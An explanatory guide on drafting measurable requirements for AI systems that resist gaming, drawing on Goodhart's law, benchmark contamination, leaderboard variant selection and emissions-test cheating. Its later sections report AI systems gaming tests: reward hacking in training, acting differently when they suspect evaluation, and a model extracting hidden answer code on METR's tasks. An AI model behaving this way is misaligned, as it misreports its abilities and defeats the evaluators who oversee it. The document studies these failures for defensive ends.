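# Writing measurable behavioural requirements for AI systems that vendors cannot game

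## What a behavioural requirement is and how it can be gamed

A behavioural requirement for an AI system states what the system must or must not do, in terms that someone can check by looking at its outputs and actions rather than at how the vendor built it. Public agencies, companies and regulators write such requirements when they buy or license AI, much as regulators have long written performance standards for engines and medicine bottles. Here, "buyer" means whoever sets the requirement, including a regulator that buys nothing. The vendor supplies the system, and the evaluator tests it. Gaming means raising the measured result without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. Vendors do this, and so do AI systems, sometimes without anyone at the vendor intending it.

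In an invented example, a benefits agency wants to buy an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers claimants' questions about what they can claim and when. The agency requires wrong answers on at most 2% of questions and no answer on at most 5% of answerable ones. Without the 5% limit, an assistant could meet the 2% limit by declining every question. This problem also occurs in published measures. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a set of metrics for scoring language models against written rulebooks, leaves declined prompts out of its compliance score. Rhodes and Singer note that a model can therefore raise its score by refusing selectively, without meeting any more obligations.

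### Quality, measure, test and pass mark

The agency's two percentages are only the last part of its requirement. The agency wants claimants to come away with correct information they can act on. Nobody can observe that directly across a year of conversations, so the agency picks a measure, which is a number computed from test results. Here the measures are the share of wrong answers and the share of missing ones. The test consists of test cases and a scorer. Each test case is an input with a rule for judging the result, and the scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether the system passed the case. The pass mark is the result at which the requirement counts as met. If the contract names the test and the agency's duty to accept and pay depends on the result, the test is an acceptance test.

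A system can reach the pass mark without having the required quality, because each link in this chain can fail separately. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models, and distinguishes the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Most of the articles reviewed defined their phenomenon (78.2%), but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, the degree to which the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. A buyer who adopts an existing benchmark may therefore be relying on a disputed definition, or on a score that has not been shown to support the claim.

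Automated scoring widens the gap between what the agency wants and what the test measures. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and warns that automating the scoring pulls them toward whatever a machine can score easily. An answer key would let the agency mark thousands of replies overnight, but it would also pass a correct reply that no claimant could understand.

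The US Air Force has long organised its testing around this distinction. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing checks an aircraft against its contractual specifications, while operational testing checks whether representative personnel can use it to accomplish the mission in realistic conditions. An aircraft that passes the developmental tests but fails the operational ones is sent back.

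Requirements for AI systems are especially hard to write because nobody can list in advance everything claimants might ask. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes starting from the test instead. In its example, the system shall tell dogs from cats in Germany with 90% reliability, and an attached statistical model describes what those dogs and cats look like. The agency's 2% needs a similar model of claimants' questions, because the figure means little unless the requirement specifies which questions it covers.

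### Requirements on process and on documents

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity they target: planning, acting or output. Behavioural requirements belong to the output stage, where a rule specifies a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A rule on acting prescribes a technology or a step, such as retraining the assistant whenever benefit rates change. A rule on planning requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and write procedures for them, as the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to do under regulations it issued in 1996. Requirements for documents, such as a risk assessment, a quality manual or a description of the training data, usually belong with planning rules.

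Coglianese and Lazer conclude that planning rules can work well where firms differ a great deal and outputs are hard to monitor, and both conditions often hold for AI. But a vendor can produce every required document and still supply an assistant that gives a widow the wrong deadline. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols, but offers little guidance on what an evaluation should contain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that a process step suited to credit scoring may be quite wrong for moderating platform content.

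Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and had three language models judge whether an assistant could obey or break each one in a single response or tool call. The answer was yes for 68.0% of the rules in the specifications that AI vendors publish for their own models, but for only 25.4% of those in conduct regulation, such as the EU's rules for investment firms. For Article 50 of the EU AI Act, on telling people that they are dealing with an AI, the figure was 39.3%. The researchers had predicted at least 60%, but the duty applies to how the provider designs the system, not to what the assistant says. These figures call for caution because the judges were models, though the gap between kinds of document widened when Rhodes and Singer corrected it against a human expert's reading of 60 items. A buyer who pastes regulation into a contract will therefore take on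 many duties that no test of the assistant can check.

The buyer also needs permission to test the product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that found that the licence for a new AI platform forbade any "test or review" of it. The clause was removed in last-minute negotiation.

### Why a stated test attracts effort

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the popular version treats as one. In the paper, G is the true goal, M is the metric, and a regulator accepts only cases where M reaches some threshold.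 For the agency, G is how well an assistant serves claimants, M is its test result, and the threshold is the pass mark.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without misconduct. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, selecting for high M also selects for lucky noise, and this is true of any imperfect measure. Suppose five vendors each offer an assistant with a true error rate of 3%, and each assistant answers 200 test questions. Each has about a 28% chance of making four errors or fewer, which would meet a 2% limit. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 81%.

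In the extremal variant, selection pushes M into a region where its old relation to G no longer holds. Among ordinary assistants, those that give fewer wrong answers tend to know the benefit rules better. An assistant tuned very hard toward zero errors may achieve this by being vague, since "it depends on your circumstances" is seldom wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes abruptly as optimisation increases.

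Causal Goodhart arises from the regulator's own intervention. The agency notices that answers citing a regulation are usually right, because looking up the regulation carefully produces both the citation and the correct answer. It then requires a citation in every answer, so wrong answers carry citations too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an equivalent example from model training: when informative answers tend to be longer and better, an automatic scorer can learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores yields longer answers of no higher quality.

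The adversarial variant involves an agent with its own goals. For example, a vendor that learns the agency draws its test from last year's call log can load the assistant with answers to those calls. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had a reason to exploit the metric from agents whose reason comes from the regulator's incentive. They call the second case a cobra effect, after the story (possibly apocryphal) that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed them. The agency's vendor fits the second case because it is paid when the assistant passes the test.

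El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, with long tails favouring the strong form. For the agency, an assistant that very occasionally tells a claimant to close a valid claim is therefore a greater concern than one whose unmeasured faults are all small.

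Goodhart's law concerns the measure. For where the effort goes, the standard account is that of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their opening case is the dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and writing in favour of the tested basics. In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks at a cost that depends on the total, and receives a fixed sum plus a rate, α, times the measured result. With α above zero, an hour on the measured task earns money and an hour on the unmeasured task earns none, so all the attention moves to the measured one. Their first proposition concerns a home contractor whose punctuality the owner can measure and whose care the owner cannot. If the job is worthless without care, the best linear contract sets α to zero and pays a flat fee, even when the contractor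 does not mind risk. (The result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.)

Suppose the agency pays a bonus for every tenth of a percentage point that the error rate falls below 2%. The vendor's engineers stop working on plain language, which nobody scores, and spend their time on the error rate.

The argument depends on the two tasks competing for effort. When the second task cannot be measured at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best reward for the first has the same sign as B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the buyer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how steeply the marginal cost of effort on the unmeasured task rises. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should shrink, possibly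 to nothing. If they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and a strong reward improves both. For example, a better index of current benefit rules probably makes answers both more accurate and easier to explain, whereas cutting long explanations to avoid errors sacrifices explanation for accuracy. The buyer has to ask which kind of work the pass mark will encourage.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI systems. They prove that a system optimised partly on an evaluation signal, with a fixed budget of effort, will put less effort into every quality the evaluation leaves out than an ideal allocation of the same budget would. They also prove that coverage shrinks as a system gains tools, because the number of pairs of tools grows faster than the number of tests (ten tools make 45 pairs). The theorem does not show that a tested system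 is worse than an untested one, and it assumes a fixed budget, whereas payment for passing can enlarge a vendor's budget. It still gives the agency a reason to measure more than one thing, as the agency already does by limiting missing answers to 5%.

### The routes by which a test fails

These pressures reach a test by six routes.

- The vendor trains toward the cases. The blunt form is contamination: test cases, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a subtler form, in which developers select training examples that closely resemble the test's.
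- The vendor chooses which version or result to show. It builds twenty assistants, runs them all on a practice test and submits the luckiest.
- The vendor uses loose wording or scope. If nobody has defined "question", a message in Polish, or one that asks two things at once, may drop out of the count.
- The system exploits the scorer. This is a case of specification gaming, where an AI system meets the letter of its task or scorer and defeats the purpose. If the scorer is a language model with a weakness for confident prose, training against it will produce confident prose.
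- The system behaves differently under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognising, or suspecting, that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models voiced this only rarely in its environments, though a count of voiced suspicions misses the unvoiced ones. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) concludes that evaluators can no longer assume that behaviour in a test is behaviour in use.
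- The delivered system changes later. In the fourth month the vendor swaps in a cheaper model, and the test result now describes a product that no claimant is using.

Several of these can inflate a score at once, and evaluators cannot tell from the score which ones did. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI tests, therefore puts contamination, gameability and evaluation awareness under one heading, where evaluators are asked to report what they did about each.

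### Telling gaming from honest improvement

A vendor can work hard to pass a requirement without gaming it. If it studies the agency's sample questions, finds that the assistant misreads housing rules and fixes that, claimants benefit. Testing the assistant on new questions of the same kind separates real improvement from gaming, because the gain from gaming disappears on them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose the error rate on the agency's published questions falls from 6% to 1.5%. The assistant has improved if its error rate on newly drawn questions is also near 1.5%, but it has only learned the published questions if that rate is still nearly 6%.

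Some drop in scores on fresh cases is only regressional Goodhart, which shows that part of the gain was not real, not that anybody cheated. New questions alone also won't expose every kind of gaming. A trick that fools the scorer will fool it on new questions too, so catching it requires a different judge. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will behave well on the next one, so catching it requires conditions that the system cannot tell from ordinary use.

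### Precision cuts both ways

To refuse payment, the agency needs the 2% threshold, a definition of a wrong answer and a procedure for counting wrong answers. The vendor can also use each of these to work out what to optimise and, by omission, what it can neglect. Asking only for an "accurate and helpful" assistant would avoid much of this problem, but no vendor could train toward that requirement and no court could decide whether the vendor had met it.

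Regulators of physical products have long faced this problem. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Cary Coglianese describes the early US standard for child-resistant medicine containers. Manufacturers met it with caps that adults also struggled to open, and frustrated adults left the bottles open. The manufacturers had not cheated, because the standard did not adequately cover ease of use for adults. Diesel engine makers, however, gamed their standard deliberately. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how makers of heavy truck engines in the 1990s, and later Volkswagen, programmed engines to meet the prescribed emissions test and switch to another mode on the road, where Volkswagen's emitted more than 40 times the permitted level. The emissions limit and the test procedure were both exact and enforceable, but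 the exact procedure meant that engineers knew under which conditions the engine had to be clean.

A hidden test, whose cases the vendor does not see beforehand, partly resolves the dilemma. The agency can publish the pass mark, the definition of a wrong answer and the kind of question it will ask, and withhold only the questions. The vendor will still know which qualities count toward payment, so it will still have an incentive to neglect the ones that are not measured.

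## How vendors have optimised for published tests

The best-documented cases of vendors optimising for a test involve public benchmarks and leaderboards, because outsiders can compare what a vendor reported there with what it released. Contract tests rarely leave such a record, but vendors can use the same methods on them. The evidence that anyone meant to mislead is stronger in some cases than in others, and few cases show clearly how much a score rose.

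### Choosing which version to show

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. On the site's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 17 points above should win about 52%. Visitors bring new prompts every day, so a vendor cannot simply memorise the test.

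Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some vendors could also raise a rating by testing many private variants of a model and showing the public only the best, because the site did not require them to publish every variant's score. The researchers assembled records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025 they also sampled live contests to spot unreleased models running under aliases. They traced 27 of these to Meta in a single month, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks was included, while academic laboratories had none.

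The size of the advantage is less certain. Part of it comes from selecting for lucky noise, as in regressional Goodhart, and part from real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but give inconsistent figures, a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants and roughly 50 points from twenty. Their live experiment is small but easier to interpret. They submitted one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two copies. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference was noise, but a vendor free to discard the lower score would have gained four places. When they submitted two different candidates for a larger model, the ratings were 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

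Singh and colleagues establish that Meta had the opportunity to choose among its 27 variants by rating and that the rules let it hide the rest, but not why it tested that many. Outsiders have not seen those variants' scores, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer commonly ends up with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and has to choose among them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than its rivals' models. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) call private retries and selective disclosure rational behaviour under such rules, which seems right because a vendor that abstained would have ranked lower.

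Private testing also yields data, since every contest sends the provider a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. To test the effect of such data, they trained versions of a model on a fixed budget and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that closely tracks Arena rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Training this way may well make a model better for Arena's visitors, but the rating is misleading when a vendor presents it as evidence of general quality.

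LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed the study soon after it appeared. It said it had published its policy on pre-release testing, all providers were welcome to submit models, and one provider's choice to run more tests did not make the arrangement unfair to the others. It also challenged the study's simulation and its figures for open models. Opening pre-release testing to all providers addresses the charge of favouritism better than it addresses the statistical objection, because if every provider tested thirty variants, every published rating would be the best of thirty. Fresh votes after release should gradually remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but only if the site keeps rating the model the vendor released.

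In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in a note to the chart that the rating belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and tightened its policy. It then rated the downloadable version, which entered the ranking in about 32nd place. Meta denied training on test sets, which is a separate accusation. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

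Meta's own note confirms that it tuned the entry for conversation, which makes this the firmest evidence of intent among the AI cases but also complicates any charge of concealment. The thirty-place gap is between two different products, one of which customers could not get. The experimental version may have deserved its votes. If the agency's vendor did the same, the assistant that passed the test would be a good one, but claimants would never get to use it.

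### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is harder to see from outside, because vendors seldom disclose what they trained on. To look for it, Zhang and colleagues in 2024 had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new questions similar in difficulty to the GSM8K word problems, and tested models on both sets. According to Cruz and Aji, accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new questions for models in the Phi and Mistral families, and nearly every size of model in those families showed the effect. A later version of the GSM1k study put the largest drop at 8%. The leading commercial models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the models with the biggest drops solved many of the new problems.

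A drop on the twin does not show what inflated the old score. GSM8K had been public since 2021, so copies could have entered the training data through ordinary web collection. A developer could also produce the same drop by training on thousands of generated problems in GSM8K's style, without including any of its questions.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, contaminated models deliberately, so they knew how much test material each one had seen. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the questions and solutions from the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. The researchers then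 tested the models on problems with the wording changed but the numbers kept, and on problems with the numbers changed but the wording kept. Either change brought scores down to the level of the uncontaminated models, whatever the model size or number of copies. The models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics they could apply to the altered problems.

Exposure left a trace well before it moved the score. Besides counting correct answers, Schaeffer and colleagues measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the text of the reference solutions. They fitted the loss to a standard curve:

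L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

Here C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of copies of the test, and C₀ and α describe how quickly loss falls as C grows. E is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model trained with even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so if the curve holds, no amount of training on clean text would have matched that single copy. Yet one copy did not help the models get more answers right. A vendor with access to the loss could therefore detect a leak that would not show in the published score.

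Model size had two opposing effects. Larger models gained more from the same number of leaked copies, as measured by the proportional fall in their loss. But when Schaeffer and colleagues kept training on fresh text, up to sixteen times the usual amount for a model's size, the advantage from contamination shrank, and larger models lost it more readily. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and train on far more fresh text, and the experiment cannot show which effect is stronger at that scale. The contamination was also heavy. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text. Stray copies on the web would make up far less than that, though a developer who fine-tuned on the test afterwards might reach that share.

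Models also reproduced memorised solutions less reliably when their output was more random. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Raising the temperature from 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token, to 1 cut the scores of lightly contaminated models by about half and those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The effect was largest for long solutions, since one wrong token can disrupt the rest of a memorised answer. A vendor that insists on an unusually low temperature for the agency's test but uses a different one in service should have to explain why.

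### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

Contamination is only one reason a test stops being informative. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and writes a fix. Automatic tests that the model does not see then check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores in February 2026, by which time the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision.

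Part of the trouble was the scoring. OpenAI took 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, and gave each to at least six engineers, who found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the original programmers had fixed three issues at once and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could pass none of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above what the leading models already scored.

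OpenAI then noticed that GPT-5.2 was solving 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over fifteen turns per problem, to try to elicit details that could have come only from training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and repair of a problem when given little more than the problem's identifying number.

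The questioner had access to the answers and might have revealed some of them, so OpenAI used a second automated judge to check for this and reviewed its published examples by hand. Those examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not that any vendor planned it, because the repairs are in public code repositories that many developers use for training. OpenAI says that models did better on problems they had seen, but it does not estimate how many points the exposure added to their scores. OpenAI also competed on this benchmark, though it included its own model among the contaminated ones.

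The two defects made each other worse. A model can pass a well-made problem by programming well or by remembering the answer. When the tests require a function name that the problem doesn't mention, even a skilled model has to remember or guess the name. Faulty problems therefore favour models that have seen the answers, and they matter most near the top of the ranking, where the leading models have already solved nearly everything else. The agency could have the same problem. If 1% of its answer key is out of date, an assistant that answers every question correctly uses up half its 2% error allowance because the scorer marks those correct answers wrong, while an assistant that has learned the key, mistakes included, uses none of it.

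Mistakes in a test's answer key can also hide a real difference between models. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K, but that Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a version researchers had corrected.

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which investigators using AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 passes. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. If 200 were broken, at least 56 were. Some of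 the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair would pass. Others had tests that enforced requirements the instructions omitted or contradicted, so a pass suggests a lucky guess, a good reading of the surrounding code, or prior knowledge. An unknown part of the rise in scores therefore reflects flaws in the tests, and the audit does not show whether vendors exploited those flaws or benefited from them by accident.

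### Volkswagen and Intel

In most of these AI cases, outsiders have to infer the vendor's intent because they cannot see the training data or the company's internal decisions. The evidence of intent was clearer in two cases from other industries.

Volkswagen's diesel engines had software that switched them between test and road modes. It detected the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, because a car on laboratory rollers follows a set schedule and nobody steers it. Repeating the official test could not have exposed this. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory.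 On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the roads or the equipment.

The measurements appeared in May 2014. Volkswagen attributed them to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The company admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models. The road tests had established the size of the gap, but it was the confession and the code that proved intent, and regulators got both because they could keep new cars off the market.

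The Intel case concerned a compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes a suite of programs for comparing the speed of computers. In early 2024 it marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because an Intel compiler had applied a transformation that relied on advance knowledge of one program in the suite and its data, and that had little use elsewhere. The program, xalancbmk, converts XML documents into other formats. It is one of ten in the suite's main integer test, and the overall score is their geometric mean, so doubling the speed of one program multiplies the score by 2^(1/10), an increase of about 7%. An increase of that size is valuable to a vendor because rival processors differ by similar amounts.

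SPEC could reject the results without judging Intel's intent, because its rules already required an optimisation to benefit a wider class of programs than the benchmark itself, and this one did not. Many of the rejected results came from server manufacturers that had used Intel's compiler to test their own machines and may not have known about the transformation. Similarly, if the agency's vendor builds its assistant on another company's model, it could report an inflated score in good faith.

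### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

A buyer is much more likely to have a good published score and a disappointing trial than a confession or even a twin test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an example in November 2026. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch's own work, which people graded. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

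*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method and covers a round from the month before. The tasks include designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. A model's score is the share of rubric items its output satisfied, and the items are those Epoch would use to judge a person. Epoch would hand a task over to a model that scored 100% on it. In that round the two companies' earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

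Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 went on to set a record of 174 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. OpenAI's newer model had therefore gained several points on benchmarks, but it averaged 65% on Epoch's work, the same as its predecessor. This could be read as gaming, since a vendor that trained toward the benchmarks would produce the same pattern. Hong and colleagues name such training as one reason why benchmark scores overstate real usefulness.

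There are also innocent explanations, some of them supported by evidence. Two models can get the same index score for different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics component but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. If GPT-6.2 Astra kept that profile, its strength in mathematics would raise its index score but help it little with a chart or a research plan. Results also depend on which tasks are tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but rated it poor at software engineering. They had released that test earlier the same month, which left OpenAI little time to train for it, so the model's abilities evidently extend beyond the older benchmarks.

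Epoch's measure is also limited because it reflects the work and taste of one small organisation. Its rubric items differ in difficulty, so 17 points may represent a few hard requirements or many easy ones. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Changes like that can change the average even when no model has changed, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the repeated 65%.

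New questions matched to the index's benchmarks, as GSM1k was matched to GSM8K, could help to tell gaming from a difference in strengths. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower on the new questions than on the old ones and Fable 5.2 did not, that would suggest Astra had been trained on the old ones, deliberately or accidentally. If both models scored as well as before, the benchmarks would be measuring a real ability that Epoch's work doesn't need much. The agency would have to choose between the same two explanations if a bidder with excellent published scores did badly in its trial. It could reject the assistant on the trial alone, but it would need results on new questions to accuse the bidder of gaming.

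## How AI systems themselves defeat tests

An AI system can also defeat a test without anyone at the vendor intending it. Even if the vendor kept the test questions out of the training data and submitted the same version it sells, the score can still be too high because the system earned marks without doing the task.

### Training rewards whatever the scorer accepts

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and the training program makes attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. These ratings are the program's only information about what the developers wanted. Suppose a programming task asks for a function that sorts any list, and the scorer tries it on three lists. A function that sorts will get full marks, and so will one that stores the three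 sorted lists. On a harder task, the model may write a proper solution once in a thousand attempts and a shortcut once in fifty, so training will strengthen the shortcut twenty times as often. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is specification gaming learned in training, and the model may do it again if a similar shortcut would pass a buyer's test.

*CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports an early case in a leading commercial model. The researchers studied a reasoning model, which writes out its working (its "chain of thought") before it answers or acts, and commonly found explicit plans to subvert the task in that working. During a training run, they had another model, GPT-4o, read the working and flag reward hacking in programming tasks. This monitor did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

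*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues using openly available models and tools. A range of models consistently learned to hack the scorer. The researchers had prepared the models for this, through either the prompt or specially written training documents, so the result is good evidence that training strengthens a shortcut the model already knows about. It is weaker evidence of how often a model would discover one unaided.

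The agency's vendor could cause the same problem without meaning to. If its scorer accepts any reply that contains the correct payment date, training will favour replies that list several dates.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had reviewed them, as the terms of access required. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day and recording how consistently it finishes each one.

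METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using methods "disallowed by the task", instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs with detected cheating.

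| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Dropping the runs would be neutral only if the model cheated at random, and it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. That is why the upper limit of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Even with every run included, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, according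 to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of its leading rivals. It also cautioned that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the record rate is partly a result of METR's set-up.

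A contract needs one result, whereas an evaluator can publish three figures and explain its doubts. Suppose the agency's assistant can search the web, and in a test of 1,000 questions it finds the answer key for 40 of them and copies the answers. It gets 18 of the other 960 wrong. If the agency counts the 40 as failures, the error rate is 5.8% and the assistant fails. If the agency drops them, the rate is 1.9%, and if it counts them as correct, the rate is 1.8%. The assistant passes under either of the last two rules, so the vendor will argue for one of them.

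A requirement therefore has to specify, before anyone runs the test, what counts as cheating and how the evaluator will score it. For a purchase, the best default is to count cheating as failure, because the agency is paying for answers that the assistant can produce in service, where there will be no answer key to copy. Excluding the cases would reward an assistant for cheating on the hardest questions, since those questions would drop out of the count. The evaluator should still report the number of cheating runs separately, because a 5.8% error rate that comes mostly from copying needs a different remedy from one that comes from mistakes about housing rules.

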